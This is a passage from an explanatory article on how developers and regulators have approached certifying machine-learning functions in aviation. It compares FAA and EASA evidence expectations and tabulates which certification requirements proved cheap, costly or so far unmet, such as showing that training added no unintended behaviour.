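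An issue paper settles how an applicant will show compliance but does not approve any equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues see the project as evidence that existing processes can accommodate machine learning, which seems fair for level D. Collins described the training environment's tools and settings, but Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention any qualification of the framework.

The FAA may ask for less evidence about training than EASA, even at higher levels. The FAA has expressed concern that the draft industry standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics, including the model's precision, its expected error, the confidence in that error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. All six are easier to measure on a finished model or its data than to infer from training records.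 But a company that wants approval from both regulators would need both kinds of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the duplicated cost could make some products uneconomic.

### What was cheap, what was costly and what nobody could show

The attempts differ too much for a tally of met and unmet objectives to be meaningful, but developers largely spent their effort on the same kinds of work.

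| Requirement | What the attempts found | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the training tools and keep versions under control | Air Sight did this for major changes, and Collins described its tools and settings to the FAA | Low |
| Plan the work and manage configurations | Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel found the DO-178C objectives achievable at any level | Low |
| Record where the data came from and in what conditions | Air Sight lacked lighting and weather details for some images | Low at collection, high afterwards |
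| Describe the operating conditions | Werner succeeded, but had to devise a format | Moderate |
| Update an approved model | Air Sight had no structured process | Unknown, probably high |
| Guarantee performance on new inputs in theory | The ANITI team found prohibitive computing costs and very limited guarantees, even for a simple function | High, with little return |
| Show that training added no unintended behaviour | Collins listed it as an open question, and the ADIMA team found defeaters | Nobody has shown how |
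| Qualify the training framework | No published example seems to exist | Nobody has shown how |

The requirements that are easy to meet call for a specific output, such as a list of versions or a plan, and a reviewer can check whether it exists. Requirements for data records are easy to meet for the same reason, but only while the team can still make the records.

Of the problems in the last two rows, unintended behaviour matters more than framework qualification. A team can avoid qualifying the framework by taking no certification credit from it. Teams have no similar way to avoid unintended behaviour, because testing covers only the situations that testers thought of or happened to sample. So far, developers have dealt with this problem by choosing functions where a pilot can ignore a wrong answer.

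Some of the missing answers may already exist. If two audits of the traffic detector took place, the authorities have probably reviewed its plans and at least some of its development, including how Daedalean handled the training environment. But Certification Review Items and issue papers are usually confidential, so the next applicant can't read them. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed versions of these documents for common uses of AI, which would let a team building a runway detector start from what Daedalean and Collins have already agreed with the authorities.
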